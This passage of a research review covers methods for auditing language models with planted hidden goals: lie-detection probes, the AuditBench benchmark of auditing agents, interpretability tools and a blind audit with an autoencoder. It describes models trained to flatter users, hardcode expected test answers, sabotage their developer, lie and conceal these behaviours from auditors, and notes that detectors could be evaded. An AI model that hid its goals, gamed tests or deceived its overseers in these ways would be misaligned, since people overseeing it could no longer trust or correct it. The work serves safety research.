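Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that no researcher had planted. Models developed in China often repeat the Chinese government's position on sensitive subjects. The team asked 90 questions on such subjects to five sizes of Qwen and to Kimi K3. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer from 0 (fully truthful) to 100 (as deceptive as possible), and the team kept only answers rated below 10 or above 90. All four types of probe scored 0.98 or more on every model with at least 9 billion parameters. Self-report scored 1.00 on Kimi K3 but only 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models, so the probes did clearly better on some models.

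The test is easier than it sounds, because between 81% and 92% of each model's answers fell in the middle of the scale and were not used. Depending on the model, the honest answers came from between 2 and 22 of the questions, so the probe could have gained some of its accuracy by reacting to the subject of the question. The labels came from a judge that saw only the question and the answer, so for anyone with access to such a judge, the probe adds nothing about these answers beyond what the text shows. It would be useful to someone whose only available judges shared the models' censorship, which is the situation the researchers had in mind.

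The experiment also doesn't show directly what the models believe. A model that has absorbed one version of an event during training may repeat it sincerely. The probes' strong performance is some evidence that these models don't believe what they say, but this inference assumes that the probes detect lies.

### From teams of people to auditing agents

A lie detector helps only if someone already suspects the goal, since there has to be a denial to test. In an audit, the investigator starts without knowing what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. People can do this only once with the same model, because afterwards they know the answer, so later researchers used AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

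In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for agents to audit. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or growing peppier as a conversation goes on. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that showed it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described a model with it.

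Many of the models then confessed as soon as they were asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. The weaker method used only examples of replies that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised replies in which a model had confessed. With two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of concealing it, there are four versions of each.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and set the model's instructions, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model in each of 13 conditions, for more than 11,000 audits in total.

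| Added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first few words of the model's reply. In the automated versions, another language model writes many varied prompts and gives the investigator all the results. When the agent had to use the three techniques by hand, it did no better than with chat alone.

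### Where the internal tools helped

Five of the tools worked on activations. The agent could steer the target towards honesty or confession, list active features with a sparse autoencoder, decode the target's intermediate predictions, or have another model describe an activation in words. The tools' effect depended heavily on how the target had been made.

| Planted through | Concealment training | Internal tools, on average, compared with chat |
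|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Within about a percentage point |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

The tools averaged in the top row varied widely. Steering towards honesty did 11 points worse than chat on those models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. But automated text completion reached 86.6% on the same models. It works particularly well on them because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when given raw text to continue. No tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points against the hardest targets, which were planted through conversations and had the stronger concealment.

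One model had been trained on documents that made it sceptical of AI regulation, but only when specific laws came up. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, after features for AI governance and criticism of government systems led it to ask about AI policy. With the tool that describes activations in words, it succeeded in 14. Automated prefilling and automated text completion, which don't use internal evidence, each reached 15.

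Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent one extra tool at a time, so they measured what an internal tool adds to ordinary chat, not what it adds to the best prompting tool. An internal tool might still find behaviours that prompting misses, but the results give no strong reason to expect this.

### Why evidence may not help the investigator

The researchers had refined their tools by checking whether each tool's output contained useful clues about the planted behaviour. Tools that passed this check often failed to improve the audits, for three reasons.

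Agents may underuse a tool or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion by hand was available, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the model's response, they often began it with words the model would probably have produced anyway, which reveals nothing.

A noisy tool can also lead agents away from questions that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and agents then investigated those faults. Agents with summaries of earlier test conversations asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. They found some behaviours more often than with chat alone, but missed others that chat would have revealed.

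Finally, an agent may have the right clue and fail to see what it means. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which is close to the truth, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Agents can misread behavioural evidence too. For the increasingly peppy model, the summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents took it for flattery.

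None of these failures is a fault in the evidence itself, and a more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, might avoid many of them. But a better investigator would also ask better questions in ordinary chat, so it isn't obvious that the internal tools would benefit more than chat would.

### A blind audit with the autoencoder

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, did better on the model from the original auditing game. Marks's team had first trained that model on text that included documents about an invented Oxford study. According to the study, the automatic scorers used to train chatbots share 52 mistaken preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate or disliking advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

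Earlier audits had succeeded only with access to the training data. In a 2025 study, agents succeeded using a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents, but failed using one that was not trained on them. The first autoencoder may therefore have given the agents an indirect way to search the documents. To rule this out, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text only.

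The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. It had to do more than list odd habits. A report succeeded only if it established that the model knew its behaviours exploited documented flaws in the scorers. How much the autoencoder helped depended on what else the agent had:

- With no training data, agents that had the autoencoder could find the cause, which the researchers had not reliably seen with any earlier tool.
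- With all the training data to search, adding the autoencoder raised the success rate further.
- With only the text from the first stage, searching worked so well that the autoencoder brought no benefit.

The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of these conditions. It found features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

Agents did better with the first-stage text alone than with all the data. They seem to have assumed that misbehaviour comes from the later stages, and spent their time searching there. An auditor who searches the right part of the training data may not need to look inside the model, but outsiders seldom have a developer's training data, and a developer may have too much of it to know where to search.

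In a typical successful audit without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the autoencoder over the reply, and found phrases like "known reward model biases". The autoencoder helped agents explain habits that had already shown up in conversation, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. That fits with *AuditBench*, where the task was to find a behaviour and prompting worked best.

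The explanation may have come from the autoencoder rather than from the audited model's activations. The part of the autoencoder that writes the descriptions started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the invented study, which its descriptions sometimes named. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had shown that a describing model can supply facts that were never in its target. That possibility would matter little to an auditor who only wants to know what the training put into the model, since both copies learned it from the same documents. But it would weaken the claim that the model's activations represented the scorers as it added the chocolate. A good check would be to run the same autoencoder on the activations of an ordinary model, where any mention of the study would have to come from the autoencoder.

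The marking may also have slightly favoured the autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an earlier set of marking rules but added a clause that gives credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the old rules undervalued reports that used such evidence. They adjusted the new rules to agree with 22 reports marked by hand before applying them to all the runs.

### How far planted goals resemble real ones

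Some features of planted models make them easier to catch than models that pick up a goal in ordinary training. Planting a goal usually takes a short period of training on one subject, and Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that this leaves clear traces in a small part of a model's activations. A goal that developed gradually over a long and varied training run might be spread more widely through the activations.

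The planted models also seem to retain their instructions. In one transcript from Hollinsworth's tests, the model that invents citations writes in its reasoning that "the context specifically says" what to do if a user asks about them, then recites the rule, although its prompt contained no such rule. This is closer to following instructions than to pursuing aims of its own. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their models probably still resemble models acting on a prompt in some ways, and that lying that arose differently might look different inside the model.

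They also point out that the test is circular, because showing that a model is lying requires evidence that it believes otherwise, and finding that evidence is already a kind of lie detection. Every verified liar therefore reveals its lies somewhere, in these cases in its written reasoning. A model that hid its beliefs everywhere could never be included in the test, though safety researchers worry about that kind of model most. Cooney's team also did not train any of their models to evade the detectors, which a deceptive model might learn to do.

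Other flaws make internal tools look worse than they are. If a model with a planted goal has learned to deny it by reflex and holds no contrary belief, a probe for lying should find nothing, and that result should not be scored as a miss. Cooney and colleagues raise this doubt especially about models built on Llama 3.3 70B, which they found had limited ability to report on itself. All the main *AuditBench* results come from that model. Sheshadri and colleagues reply in effect that their models must have had some awareness of their behaviours, since many confessed before the concealment training. The doubt affects their audits less than tests of lie detectors, because an audit succeeds by identifying what the model does, whatever the model believes about it.

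Concealment makes a large difference too. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's usual audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two harmless models. The result is encouraging, but five models is a small sample, and the test provides little evidence about saboteurs that conceal what they do.

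Researchers can instead study faults that nobody planted, where internal tools have had mixed results. The autoencoder helped trace Opus 4.6's unprompted replies in Russian to faulty training data, and Hollinsworth's probes did well on political falsehoods. But similar tools did not improve predictions in Karvonen's experiment, where the cause of the behaviour was in the prompt. A planted goal usually does not appear in the prompt, and that difference may matter more than whether anyone planted the behaviour. Researchers could test this by planting some habits that depend on a visible cue and some goals that leave no trace in the prompt, then comparing how much the same tools help with each.
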